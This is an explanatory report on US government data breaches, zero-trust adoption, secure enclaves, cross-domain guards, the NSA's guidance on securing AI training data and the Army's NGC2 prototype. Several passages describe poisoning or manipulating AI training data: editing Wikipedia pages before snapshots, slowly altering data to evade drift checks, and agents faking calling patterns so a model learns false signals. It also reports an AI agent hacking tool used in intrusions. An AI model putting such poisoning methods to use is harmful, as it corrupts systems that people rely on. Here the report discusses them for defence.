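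Many governments took this danger seriously only after December 2020, when the security company FireEye noticed that someone had registered an unfamiliar phone to an employee's login. Its investigators traced the intrusion to Orion, a program that FireEye and thousands of other organisations used to monitor their networks. The attackers, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, had broken into the computers that the Texas company SolarWinds used to build Orion. They added their own code before SolarWinds signed each release, so customers who checked the signature found it genuine. The signature proved only that the update came from SolarWinds and couldn't show that its contents were safe, just as a hash can't show that a labeller was honest.

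About 18,000 customers installed a tainted update to Orion, a network-monitoring program, starting in March 2020. The attackers went further into the networks of about 100 companies and nine federal agencies, including the Treasury. Orion had to reach most of the machines on a network to monitor it, so customers had given it powerful accounts that the attackers could use. No one recognised the attack for about nine months. On 13 December the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered civilian agencies to disconnect Orion.

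### Wiretap equipment inside the telephone companies

Some suppliers hold sensitive data because the law requires it. Since 1994, American telephone companies have had to build equipment for court-ordered surveillance, which is called lawful intercept. The FBI or the police choose the targets, but the companies' networks contain the equipment and part of the record of whom the government is watching.

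In 2024 investigators concluded that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group, had broken into telephone networks around the world and reached these intercept systems. The group could then target the calls of Donald Trump and JD Vance while campaigning, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers*. In a joint statement that November, the FBI and CISA said the hackers had also stolen customers' call records and copied some information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. China denied involvement.

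By the end of the year the White House counted nine American companies among the victims, and officials thought the campaign had been running for one to two years. American and allied agencies reported in August 2025 that the group had got in largely through publicly known flaws in routers and similar equipment. At one company, a single administrator account had access to more than 100,000 routers, according to Anne Neuberger, then the deputy national security adviser.

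Officials advised people in sensitive jobs to use end-to-end encrypted messaging, which neither a telephone company nor hackers inside its network can read. The FBI had complained for years that such messaging also shuts out investigators with a warrant. In January 2025 the Treasury sanctioned a Chinese company it linked to the group, and the Federal Communications Commission, the telecoms regulator, ruled that the 1994 law obliged companies to secure their networks. The commission withdrew that ruling in November, arguing that it had misread the law and that companies were already improving their security voluntarily.

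### The FBI's own surveillance records

On 17 February 2026 the FBI began investigating abnormal activity in one of its systems, which stored data from pen registers and trap-and-trace devices. A pen register records the numbers a phone calls, and a trap-and-trace device records the numbers that call it, but neither captures the conversation. The system was unclassified, as was the OPM system from which intruders had taken clearance files.

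The public account of the breach combines official and anonymous statements, and some versions have blurred the two. Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) relied on a Justice Department notice to Congress. Nextgov/FCW quoted an FBI spokesperson and also drew on two unnamed people.

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| Someone got into an unclassified network through a third party | FBI spokesperson, on the record |
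| The breach is a "major incident" under federal security law | FBI spokesperson, on the record |
| The system held surveillance data and personal details of the people under investigation | Justice Department notice, which Bloomberg reviewed |
| The breach exposed targets' phone numbers | Two unnamed people, one of them familiar with the notice |
| The intruders had links to China | A Wall Street Journal report of a suspected connection |

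The evidence for China's role is the weakest. Nextgov/FCW could not independently confirm the connection, and the FBI named no country in its statement. The chairman and top Democrat of the House Homeland Security Committee both mentioned China in their reactions but offered no evidence. The suspicion is reasonable because Salt Typhoon had gone after the same kind of record two years earlier. But John Fokker, a former Dutch police official now at the security company Trellix, pointed out that Russia or anyone else might want the data too.

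The FBI has not identified the third party or said when the intruders first got in, so outsiders cannot tell how long the intrusion went unnoticed. The bureau said it had used all its technical capabilities to fix the problem. Bloomberg reported on 2 April, about six weeks after the first inquiry began, that the bureau had also opened a criminal investigation and begun tightening its security.

### What a list of targets tells a rival service

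A list of phone numbers can be sensitive even without names, because a foreign intelligence service knows its own agents' numbers and can search the list for them.

If such a service ran ten agents in the United States and found three of them on the list, it could warn those three, bring them home or stop contacting them. Fokker describes this as a head start in deciding whom to cut ties with. The service could also leave them in place and have them make calls that lead the FBI to investigate innocent people.

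The service will also want to know how the FBI found the three agents. If four of the service's ten agents had used the same courier, and all three exposed agents were among those four, the service would suspect the courier of working for the FBI. The probability of this happening by chance is about 3%, because only four of the 120 possible groups of three agents consist entirely of people who used the courier. The aggregation risk is most dangerous in a case like this, because the list could endanger an informant whose name and number aren't on it.

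The seven agents whose numbers are missing have less reason to worry, but the FBI may be watching them by other means and keeping those records elsewhere. A second list from another source would make the service more confident. An older list would also help, because comparing the two would show whom the FBI had added or dropped. If China was behind the 2026 breach, it may be able to make that comparison using what Salt Typhoon copied in 2024. The call records are also useful because they show each target's contacts and which of those contacts the FBI could already have discovered.

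Another theft in 2026 may have exposed FBI intelligence and surveillance staff. In September the FBI began investigating a claim by ShinyHunters, a criminal extortion group, that it had stolen data on almost all FBI agents and on job applicants. Sherman (2026) notes in *The FBI Data Breach Is a Counterintelligence Disaster* that the FBI had warned in May that the group sometimes exaggerates what it has. This time the claim looked serious. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stolen FBI data reveals employees’ roles in intelligence and surveillance* that the exposed analysts included people who work on China, Russia and electronic surveillance. The bureau has been acting as if the thieves have every employee's personal information. As with the Reaper files, a foreign intelligence service could buy the data from the thieves.

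### Nine months on a Pentagon file server

The Defense Manpower Data Center (DMDC), one of the Pentagon's main stores of personnel records, holds more than 60 million records on troops, civilian staff, contractors, veterans and their families. On 16 July 2026, DMDC discovered that a flaw in a file-sharing system had let outsiders open files on one of its servers since October 2025. The files were unencrypted and contained Social Security numbers, names, birth dates, contact details, race, sex and military job specialties, according to letters to victims quoted by Markovic (2026) in *Pentagon breach exposes personal data of more than 3 million people*.

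*Pentagon breach exposed sensitive data on nearly 3 million people* (ABC News, 2026) cites a defence official who said the breach affected 2.76 million living people and 294,000 who had died. That is about one in twenty of the centre's records. The official said that DMDC fixed the flaw immediately, but *Military personnel data exposed in breach, agency warns* (Oliverio, 2026) describes a letter notifying victims that was sent on 18 September, 64 days after the discovery.

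DMDC told victims it had no indication of misuse, but it has not disclosed who the "small number" of unauthorised users were or whether they copied the files. In *Pentagon personnel database breach exposes personal data of millions*, Cluley rightly warns against reading much into the lack of visible misuse. A foreign intelligence service would not open credit cards in soldiers' names. After nine months, it is prudent to assume that somebody has a copy of the files.

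These records are less intimate than OPM's clearance files, since nothing suggests that they cover debts, drug use or mental illness. But data brokers sell some of that information. Justin Sherman, who led the Duke University study of brokers, warned that someone could combine the breached records with brokers' data to target personnel by their debts, marriages or browsing (De La Garza, 2026, *‘Potential goldmine’*). His team had paid 12 to 32 cents per record. At those prices, a broker's record on every living person in the breach would cost between about $330,000 and $880,000, which is very little for an intelligence service. Brokers won't have records on everyone, and some of their guesses will be wrong. But the buyer could use the Pentagon's list to confirm which entries are military personnel and what jobs they do, which is what brokers are worst at identifying.

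Two Marines, one still serving, sued the Pentagon on 20 October (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon ignored cybersecurity flaws before data breach, Marines’ lawsuit says*). They argue that Pentagon policy requires the owner of a system to check its logs for suspicious activity at least once a week, and that nine months of unnoticed access shows that DMDC failed to do so (Richards, 2026, *A new class action claims a Department of War data breach*).

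This inference is plausible but not certain. Even if the access began on the last day of October, there should have been at least 36 weekly checks before the discovery. If each check had only a 10% chance of catching the intruders, and the checks were independent, the chance of missing them every time would be 0.9^36, or about 2%. But the checks may not have been independent, because staff could have looked for the wrong signs every week. The intruders may also have opened files on only a few days. DMDC could settle the question by publishing what its logs recorded and who read them.

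The plaintiffs' losses are weaker evidence. Both men report fraudulent purchases with their debit cards, but card numbers are not among the kinds of data DMDC listed, so the thieves may have got them elsewhere. The Marines also cite the DoW Office of Inspector General's advisory *The DoW's FY 2025 Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026), dated 16 July, the day DMDC found the flaw. They say the inspector general found that the department's information security programme had been ineffective for five years. That finding covers the whole department and doesn't show what went wrong on this server.

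DMDC offered victims 12 months of credit monitoring, while OPM's victims eventually got ten years. It has not explained why a server for sharing files held data on three million people. How long such a server keeps files can matter as much as how well it is secured. If an office uploads ten files a week and deletes each after a year, an intruder who gets in for a day will find about 520, compared with ten if the office deletes files weekly. An intruder who stays for 39 weeks will see about 910 files with yearly deletion and 400 with weekly deletion, so quick deletion protects far less when nobody notices the intruder.

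### A spreadsheet, a chat archive and some escorts

In February 2022 a member of Britain's armed forces was helping to check applications from Afghans who had worked with British troops and wanted to move to Britain. He emailed contacts outside the government a spreadsheet that he thought listed about 150 people. With its hidden data, the file covered about 18,700 applicants, and it also included the names of some British special forces and intelligence staff. The Ministry of Defence found out in August 2023, when someone posted part of the list on Facebook.

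The ministry obtained a court order that banned reporting of the leak and of the order itself, and began secretly bringing Afghans to Britain. The public learned of this on 15 July 2025, when the order ended and the defence secretary, John Healey, told Parliament that the scheme would cost about £850 million. A review by Paul Rimmer, a retired intelligence official, had concluded that appearing on the list was unlikely by itself to make someone a target, partly because the Taliban had already inherited so much data from the former Afghan government. That may be true of the average applicant, but the reasoning about existing data applies less to someone whose work with the British was recorded only on this list.

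In spring 2025 a photographer captured Mike Waltz, then the US national security adviser, using a modified version of the messaging app Signal at a cabinet meeting. The company TeleMessage made the modified app, which archived officials' chats so that agencies could comply with records laws. Signal's encryption lets only the people in a conversation read it, but TeleMessage's version sent another copy to an archive, and messages were readable on the company's server on the way. In May a hacker who had broken into TeleMessage's systems told the news site 404 Media that it had taken about 20 minutes. Reuters identified more than 60 government users in the stolen material, including customs officials and diplomatic staff, though no messages from Waltz came to light. TeleMessage suspended the service within days.

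The telephone companies' intercept equipment has much the same weakness as this archive. Both give authorised readers a second way into private conversations, which unauthorised readers can also use. The records laws have a good purpose, because officials who can delete their chats can hide what they did. Agencies could keep the archive but encrypt each message on the phone with a key that only the agency holds, so the supplier couldn't read the messages it stored.

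In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for years used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems. The systems held unclassified data, some of it sensitive enough that its loss could severely damage military operations. Pentagon rules kept foreign engineers from handling this data directly, so Microsoft paired them with "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who entered the engineers' commands. The escorts were a second-person check, like those that followed Snowden's leaks, but many knew too little about the technology to tell a repair from sabotage and so offered little protection.

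Microsoft said it had told the government about the arrangement and that the escorts were trained. It stopped using engineers in China for this work within days of the report, and in August the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered an outside audit and an investigation into whether the engineers had left anything harmful behind. No public evidence shows that any of the engineers misused their access. The arrangement began as a way to provide skilled support cheaply within the rules, and it complied with their wording for about a decade.

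### The controls that were missing

The missing controls are fairly clear in every case except the FBI one, where too little is public to judge. These controls were all familiar long before 2020.

| Case | Missing control | What it would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | A firewall to stop Orion servers contacting unknown internet addresses | The hidden code could not have received orders |
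| Salt Typhoon | Prompt updates, and administrator accounts limited to part of the network | Fewer ways in, and less to reach with each stolen login |
| DMDC | Encryption, early deletion and effective log checks | Fewer readable files, and probably an earlier discovery |
| Afghan spreadsheet | A case system instead of emailed files, and a scan of attachments | The email would have carried 150 names or none |
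| TeleMessage | Independent testing before agencies used the app | Testers would probably have found the flaw first |
| Microsoft | Escorts able to judge the commands | Someone could have refused a dangerous one |

CISA later agreed, in a letter to Senator Ron Wyden, that a firewall blocking Orion's outgoing connections would have neutralised the malware. It also warned that such a rule would not be practical for every agency, because some software has to contact its maker to work. In that case, an agency can still allow connections only to the maker's addresses.

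Encryption also has limits, because a file-sharing system has to decrypt files for anyone it accepts as a user. If the flaw at DMDC made the system treat strangers as users, ordinary disc encryption would not have kept the files from them. In that case, encryption would have helped only if the keys were somewhere the system couldn't reach, for example with the office due to receive the file. Zero trust tries to close this kind of gap.

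The seven cases have little in common technically, but in each one the data left through a place that existed to move, copy or service it, where the agency's main defences did not apply and nobody was responsible for monitoring. Outsiders raised the alarm in four of the cases: FireEye, someone posting on Facebook, a hacker who talked to journalists, and ProPublica. This suggests that there are similar cases no outsider has found. It also makes an inventory of suppliers and transfer servers more urgent than another layer of defence around the main database, since an agency can't check the logs of a server it has forgotten.

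### Intrusions and the AI systems fed from the same stores

No public evidence suggests that AI played a part in any of these seven cases, but it was reportedly used in several breaches in late 2026. In November the FBI investigated an apparent hack of the National Crime Information Center, the database that American police search for wanted people and stolen property, according to the Associated Press' *FBI Investigating Apparent Hack of Its Key National Criminal Justice Database* (2026). The CIA and other spy agencies had also found a breach of an intelligence system. In December officials told The New York Times that hackers linked to China were most likely responsible for several such intrusions and had used Artex, an AI hacking tool, according to Constantin's *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (2026). The officials did not make clear how serious the breaches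 were.

A Chinese engineer had released Artex in the summer as a defensive tool, and hackers adapted it. It uses AI agents to carry out steps that once needed a person, typically by trying many known flaws that the target has not yet fixed. Officials think this let the hackers carry out several intrusions in quick succession. Joe Lin, whose company Twenty develops offensive cyber tools for the United States, said that the speed makes the attacks easier to detect. If he is right, agencies that install updates quickly and read their logs should cope with such attacks fairly well, but an agency that fails to notice intruders on a file server for nine months will not.

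Older, less noticeable kinds of intrusion may do more harm to AI systems than newer, more visible ones. Developers train models on data copied from personnel databases, call records and file servers, so a thief who breaks into those sources can take the training data without accessing the model. The thief also learns which examples the training data lacks, and therefore where the model is likely to fail.

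The public accounts of the DMDC and FBI breaches describe people gaining access to data, not changing it. But someone who can open a file can sometimes replace it, and altered records would be worse than stolen ones. An agency that had retrained a model every month on files from a server like DMDC's would have produced about nine versions while the intruders had access. To check whether any version was trained on an altered file, the agency would need safely stored hashes of the originals. Without them, the safest course would be to discard all nine versions and retrain from a copy of the data made before October.

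Hashes would not help against a rival intelligence service that had found its own agents on the FBI's list. The agents could keep calling one another and add a few calls to strangers, and the pen registers would record every call correctly. A model trained on those records to recognize spy rings would learn a calling pattern that the agents had deliberately created.

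## Controls that protect data at every stage, 2021–2026

For decades, agencies protected their data mainly by guarding the edge of the network. A firewall kept outsiders out, but anyone who logged in, even with a stolen password, could usually move between systems without further checks. In December 2021 Congress ordered the Pentagon to plan a move to zero trust across its weapon systems and its networks, including the classified ones. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Compliance with the FY 2022 National Defense Authorization* (2025) explains that defenders using this design assume an enemy is already inside. They no longer trust a person, computer or program just because it is on the network.

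### One request under zero trust

Suppose an intelligence captain wants to watch a thermal-camera clip of a river crossing. She logged in an hour ago, but the system still has to approve this request. It uses attribute-based access control, which compares facts about her with labels on the clip.

| Step | The captain's request | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Her smart card and PIN match an account with a Secret clearance | A thief has both, or an administrator invented the account |
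| Device | She is using an Army laptop with current updates | The laptop has malware that the check doesn't recognise |
| Task | Her unit assigned her to the river operation until Friday | Nobody ended an earlier assignment |
| Data label | The clip is Secret, belongs to the river operation and is open to American and British staff | Someone chose the wrong label |
| Decision | The system opens this one clip for an hour | The rule is too broad |
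| Log | The system records who opened what, when and on which machine | Nobody reads the log |

As a rule, the decision looks like this:

Allow if clearance(user) ≥ classification(clip), and task(clip) is among tasks(user), and nationality(user) is among nationalities(clip), and the device passes its check.

If any condition fails, the system denies the request. Under the older method, an administrator would have added the captain to the folder's access list, and she might have stayed on it for years. Here the same request fails on Saturday without anyone editing a list. A British officer on the operation could open this clip, but not another one labeled for Americans only.

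The method depends on accurate records. If each of the four conditions relies on a record that is right 99% of the time, and every error blocks a legitimate request, about 96% of legitimate requests succeed (0.99^4). An analyst who opens 200 files a day would be wrongly refused about eight times. In combat, commanders would press for looser rules, each of which restores some of the access that zero trust is supposed to remove.

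Identity records are still a weak spot. *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's shared networks, was looking for a company to prototype a department-wide identity system. DISA called such a system "the critical first layer" of its zero-trust design. It would also be an attractive target, because an intruder who controlled it could assign any clearance or task to any account.

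Labelling data may be harder still. Gary Kipe, a Marine colonel in the Pentagon's zero-trust office, warned in Breaking Defense (2025) that without common standards for tagging data, "we will have lost the broader fight". In January 2026, DoD OIG (2026) published concerns about how parts of the department were marking CUI. Software that controls access using labels will also enforce incorrect ones, and if a file has no label, the system must either deny everyone access or rely on a guess.

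Attribute-based access control also does little to reduce aggregation risk, because it evaluates each request separately. A user with permission to read the meal orders, the parts deliveries and the flight notices can still work out where the drone unit is. The only way to detect that someone was collecting all three would be to check the log.

Access logs are less useful for monitoring AI training than for monitoring people. A count of opened files would have exposed Manning, but a training program may legitimately read millions of files in one night, so a thief who took over its account would look normal. A better protection is to let that account read only the approved data set, from a machine with no connection to outside networks.

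### The Pentagon's 2027 deadline

The Pentagon published its zero-trust strategy in October 2022 and divided the work into 152 activities. The services must complete the first 91, called the target level, by 30 September 2027, according to the Department of the Air Force's *Office of the Chief Information Officer Conducts Zero Trust Update Deep Dive*. That deadline covers ordinary computer systems on unclassified and secret networks. *Zero Trust Sprint Update* (Resnick, 2025) gives a date of 2032 for the advanced level on those systems and a provisional date of 2030 for the target level on operational technology, the computers that run machinery such as a base's power supply. It lists no date for weapon systems. Resnick, who led the zero-trust office, expected to publish a new strategy around March 2026 that would reach beyond ordinary computer systems, according to DefenseScoop (2025).

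By February 2025, the department's 58 components (its services, commands and agencies) had completed 14% of the target-level activities, according to the U.S. Army's *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters* (2025). That took 28 months, an average of 0.5 percentage points a month. To finish on time in the remaining 31 months, they would have to average 2.8 points a month. The comparison is a little unfair, because components spent the first year writing plans, and buying one product can complete several activities at once.

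That figure is now almost two years old, and the later evidence is piecemeal. In April 2025 the inspector general reported on 11 of 45 component plans and found seven complete. The Defense Legal Services Agency had not submitted one. Some components said they had to find out what equipment they owned before they could plan to protect it, a gap auditors had also found at OPM a decade earlier. GAO (2025) found four large business-software programmes with no plan for meeting the deadline.

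Other parts of the department are well ahead. DISA's own zero-trust system, Thunderdome, met all 152 items in tests that included red teams (friendly hackers who imitate an enemy), according to AFCEA's *DISA's Zero-Trust Transformation Takes Major Step Forward* (2025). Jeanette Duncan is the chief information officer of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which now handles the clearance investigations that OPM used to run. She told a conference that "not everybody moved out at the same rate that we did", according to MeriTalk. The Air Force complained that the criteria for completing an activity were undefined. If so, two components could report the same percentage of activities completed and have quite different protection.

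Tests suggest that zero trust is worth the effort. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, reports that red teams have difficulty disrupting critical missions when well-trained staff actively defend a network built on zero-trust principles. Its fiscal 2022 assessments suggested that even a partial implementation could help experienced defenders. The zero-trust networks also had better defenders, so these results don't show how much of the benefit came from the network design.

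Paul Stanton, the Army general who directs DISA, says that giving a combatant command a complex zero-trust network without training people to run it, and expecting it to work, "is a dream" (Harper, 2026, *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era*). He also wants AI agents to change network settings automatically, to keep up with attackers who use AI. But he warns that this would be dangerous on today's networks, which are so varied that one automatic change could have unpredictable effects elsewhere.

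In late November 2026, hackers reportedly breached Cloud One, the Air Force's main cloud platform. Stone and Satter (2026) reported in *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* that the breach could put a large amount of tactical, personnel and logistics data at risk. Experts cited by Bernstein (2026) in *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust* took the breach as a sign that zero trust keeps changing and is never finished. A break-in alone doesn't prove that the design failed, because zero trust assumes that intruders will get in and is meant to limit how much they can reach afterwards.

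Civilian agencies have also had trouble putting their security plans into practice. GAO's *Cybersecurity*, published in November 2026, found that almost all of the 22 agencies it reviewed had full plans for zero trust, but only five had addressed all the federal guidance. Bracken (2026), in *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds*, identifies the five as Social Security, the General Services Administration, Labor, Transportation and Veterans Affairs. The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, and Homeland Security, which includes the border agency, are not among them. Thirteen of the 22 agencies had recorded their zero-trust progress for all their most valuable systems, six for some, and three for none.

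### Ten recommendations for AI data

Zero trust controls who can reach data but doesn't establish whether the data is fit to train a model. The guidance that the NSA's AI Security Center and its partner agencies issued in May 2025 covers both questions. It groups the dangers into three risks:

- The data supply chain: data or a model from someone else may be bad on arrival, or someone may change it afterwards. This affects every stage.
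- Maliciously modified data, which includes data poisoning. This affects every stage from collection onwards.
- Data drift: the world changes until what a model sees no longer resembles what it learned from. This affects a model in use.

The ten recommendations are more general. The stages in the table are a judgement about where each one does the most good.

| Recommendation | Stage it mainly protects |
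|---|---|
| 1. Use reliable sources and track provenance | Collection |
| 2. Check integrity with hashes | Transfer and storage |
| 3. Sign each approved revision | Labelling and preparation |
| 4. Use trusted infrastructure, including zero trust and secure enclaves | Training and use |
| 5. Classify data and control access | Storage and sharing |
| 6. Encrypt data, including during processing | Every stage |
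| 7. Store data on certified devices | Storage |
| 8. Use privacy-preserving techniques | Preparation and training |
| 9. Erase drives securely before reusing or discarding them | The end of storage |
| 10. Keep reassessing the risks | Every stage |

The eighth recommendation covers several techniques. Masking replaces real names or numbers with realistic false ones. Differential privacy adds a measured amount of random noise, which limits what anyone can learn about a single record but reduces accuracy somewhat. In federated learning, each owner trains a copy of the model on its own data and shares only the results, so allies could build a common vehicle detector without handing over their footage. The agencies acknowledge that some of these techniques may be impractical because of the computing power they require.

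Some of the advice suits web data better than military data. The agencies cite research showing that an attacker could have corrupted up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's pages in the copies that developers download by editing each page shortly before its scheduled snapshot. They recommend taking snapshots in random order or freezing edits until someone has reviewed them. For ordinary web pages, they suggest trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many sites. Combat video usually exists in only one archive, so an army can't check it this way.

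Some of the agencies' other advice now looks doubtful. They suggest outnumbering a small number of poisoned examples with clean ones until the model "forgets" them, but Souly and colleagues' experiments with 250 documents, published five months later, cast doubt on this. The agencies also say that a gradual change in a model's performance probably means drift, while an abrupt change probably means an attack. However, a patient intelligence service could alter data slowly, and an enemy that fits metal cages to its tanks within a week could cause an abrupt change without touching anyone's computers. The rule is reasonable for deciding what to investigate first, but unreliable for deciding what is safe.

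For models from outside suppliers, the agencies recommend asking for a certificate that the training data contained no known compromised material. Because the certificate covers only known problems, a supplier can honestly sign it without checking the data thoroughly. The guidance is advisory, sets no deadlines or penalties, and doesn't rank its ten recommendations by cost or importance.

### Encrypting data while a computer uses it

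Encryption at rest scrambles stored files so that someone who steals a laptop or captures a drive can't read them. Encryption in transit protects data as it moves between systems, and would have kept militants in Iraq from viewing the drone video they recorded. Both take little computing power on modern equipment. The NSA guidance recommends AES-256, which has 2^256 possible keys and which experts expect to withstand quantum computers.

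A processor normally has to decrypt data before working on it. While a model is training, its footage is therefore readable in the computer's memory, where a cloud company's administrator or an intruder with similar access could copy it. Protecting data in use means preventing this exposure.

One method is a secure enclave, a protected area in which the processor keeps a program's memory encrypted and shuts out everything else on the machine, including the operating system. It works in four steps:

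1. The processor calculates a hash of the program it has loaded into the enclave.
2. It signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. The data's owner checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program they approved.
4. If both are right, the owner sends the key that unlocks the data, and the processor decrypts it only inside the enclave.

Ukraine could use enclaves to process its combat footage on rented computers without letting the cloud company's staff see the footage. Enclaves would also have reduced the risk from the engineers in China who helped maintain Pentagon clouds, because an engineer could have repaired a machine without being able to read its memory.

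Enclaves slow a computer only slightly. In 2024, Phala Network, which sells enclave computing, measured a slowdown of less than 7% for typical language-model queries on Nvidia's H100 chips. Most of the slowdown came from encrypting data as it moved between the main processor and the graphics chip, so long jobs that move little data slow down even less.

An enclave does not protect data if the program approved to use it is malicious or badly written. An attacker on the same machine can sometimes infer secrets from how long an operation takes or which parts of memory it touches. The most serious problem for an army is that an enemy may get physical access to the machine. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University described TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory to extract secret keys from the latest Intel and AMD enclaves.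 Neither company promises that its enclaves will stop this kind of attack. An enclave therefore protects data well in a guarded data centre, but much less well in a drone that the enemy can pick up.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with data it can't read, so the data's owner doesn't need to trust the machine. In a much simplified example, two depots hold 40 and 25 missiles. Headquarters gives the first a random secret number, 700, and the second another, 200. The depots add these to their totals and send 740 and 225 to a rented server, which returns the sum, 965. Headquarters subtracts 900 and gets 65. If the numbers wrap round to zero after 999, like a car's mileage counter, the server's operator can't learn anything about either depot's stock or the total.

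Running a model requires millions of multiplications as well as additions. Real homomorphic schemes hide each number behind a little random noise, which grows with every multiplication, so the server must repeatedly reduce it before it corrupts the answer. In 2021 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, said that a calculation taking a millisecond on a laptop could take weeks on a server when the data is encrypted this way. It has since paid companies to design chips to speed up these calculations. The method is more practical for small questions, such as whether a name is on an ally's watchlist, than for analyzing 100,000 streams of drone video a month.

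Homomorphic encryption alone doesn't protect integrity. The server could add the wrong numbers, and headquarters would decrypt a wrong total with no sign of a problem.

### Links between classification levels

Agencies keep their secret networks separate from the internet, but data has to cross between them. Drone video that arrives on an unclassified link may belong with secret reports, and a warning drawn from a secret report may have to reach soldiers without clearances. Staff used to carry much of this data on discs, so the Pentagon's crackdown on removable media after the Manning leaks also obstructed legitimate work. The alternative is a cross-domain system, a device that connects two networks and limits what can pass. An NSA office tests these devices and keeps a list of approved ones.

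The simplest kind is a data diode, a fibre-optic cable with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. It lets video into the secret network, and nothing can come back along the same cable, whatever software an intruder controls. But the receiver can't signal that a piece is missing, so the sender has to repeat everything. If a file has 10,000 pieces and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting lost, the chance of the whole file arriving intact is about 0.005% (0.999^10,000) when it is sent once. Sending every piece twice raises that to 99%, if losses are independent.

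A diode that only lets data into the secret network protects confidentiality but not integrity. Computer scientists described the conflict between these two goals in the 1970s. In David Bell and Leonard LaPadula's model, information may flow only upwards, from less secret systems to more secret ones. Kenneth Biba's model of integrity is almost the reverse, because a trusted system must not take in data from a less trusted one. An agency that follows only the first model will protect its archive from theft but let in malware or poisoned footage that corrupts it.

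Data travelling in the other direction must pass through a guard, a device that inspects each file before releasing it. A guard typically rejects any format that isn't on an approved list, builds a clean copy of the rest, checks labels, searches for forbidden words, and sometimes requires a person to approve the result. Guards work well on messages with a fixed format, such as a position report of five numbers, but are weaker on pictures, where an insider can hide a message in tiny colour changes, and on free text, where a secret can be paraphrased.

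A trained model is the worst case because its file may hold billions of numbers, and no guard can identify which of them reflect something secret in the training data. The cautious approach is to apply the NSA guidance's rule on outputs to the model itself. A vehicle detector trained on secret video would then stay Secret, and the army would have to either give its drone crews clearances or accept the risk that a drone carrying a secret file will crash behind enemy lines.

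Filtering can also help between networks at the same level. Stanton, who is responsible for defending SIPRNet, is willing to let a corps commander take more risk with data in the commander's own area, but wants everything returning to the wider network to pass through a security device. He said he would not allow "a corps commander's dirty data" onto the rest of the network. Filtering this traffic limits how far one commander's mistake can spread, without making every commander work at the pace of the most cautious.

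### The Army's battlefield prototype

The Army's Next Generation Command and Control system (NGC2) is a good test of these controls because it is new, built around shared data and intended for combat. It brings maps, orders, sensor data and AI tools together on one platform. Anduril, a weapons and software company, received $100 million to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and others. Anduril said it had the prototype working in a field test eight weeks later.

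On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official who had to decide whether the NGC2 prototype was safe to use, wrote in an internal memo that the Army should treat it as "very high risk". He thought an enemy was likely to gain lasting, undetectable access. "We cannot control who sees what," he wrote, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk,’ U.S. army memo* (2025). Breaking Defense, which first reported the story, also quoted his complaint about "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight (Pomerleau, *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*).

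| Control | What Chiulli found | What officials have described since |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on what each user can open | Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or task | The Army says it mitigated the problems, without giving details |
| A log of users' actions | None | Monitoring tools noticed one application behaving oddly and isolated it |
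| Checks on software | The Army had not assessed outside companies' applications. One had 25 serious flaws, and three others each had over 200 flaws awaiting review | Every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review |

The captain could log in to such a system, but nothing after that would work as zero trust requires. The system would not compare her task with the clip's label, and without an audit trail, nobody could later find out what she had watched. These are basic failings, and the 9/11 Commission had already included an audit trail in its 2004 plan.

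Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the concerns during normal development. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, said the memo was part of a process for sorting and reducing security flaws. He also said that most problems took days or weeks to fix and that one application still needed work, according to Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’ as Companies Say Flaws*, a news aggregator's summary. That timeline is believable for access rules and logging, which developers can often add to an early version quickly, but harder to believe for more than 600 flaws in three applications. However, many of the faults that scanners report turn out to be harmless.

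Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. This doesn't address Chiulli's main complaint, because software without vulnerabilities can still show all its data to every user if nobody has set access rules.

The Army gave reporters a fuller account in August 2026, by which time NGC2 had more than 40 applications from over 60 suppliers. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that Army Cyber Command had assessed the system's defences alongside tests over the previous year, and that the Army had excluded suppliers that could not meet its security requirements. The isolated application is the most concrete evidence of improvement because it shows that someone was now monitoring the software, but it does not show that the Army was recording what each soldier opened.

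The tests also showed why strict controls are hard to keep in the field. An early version made soldiers repeatedly type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders had the suppliers redesign it so that soldiers log in once and other checks run in the background. Zero trust allows this as long as the background checks examine each request.

There is less outside evidence. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) reports that Army testers found progress in every layer of the system during an exercise in January and February 2026, but left a review of its vulnerabilities and its ability to survive new threats to later events. AFCEA's *Army Seeks Solutions for Evaluating New Technologies* says the testers are learning as they go because they have never before had to evaluate AI or a data mesh (a way of linking many separate stores of data). The U.S. Army's *Army and industry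 align on common data baseline* (2026) announced that in June the Army put Anduril in charge of the data layer that all versions of NGC2 will share. The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032.

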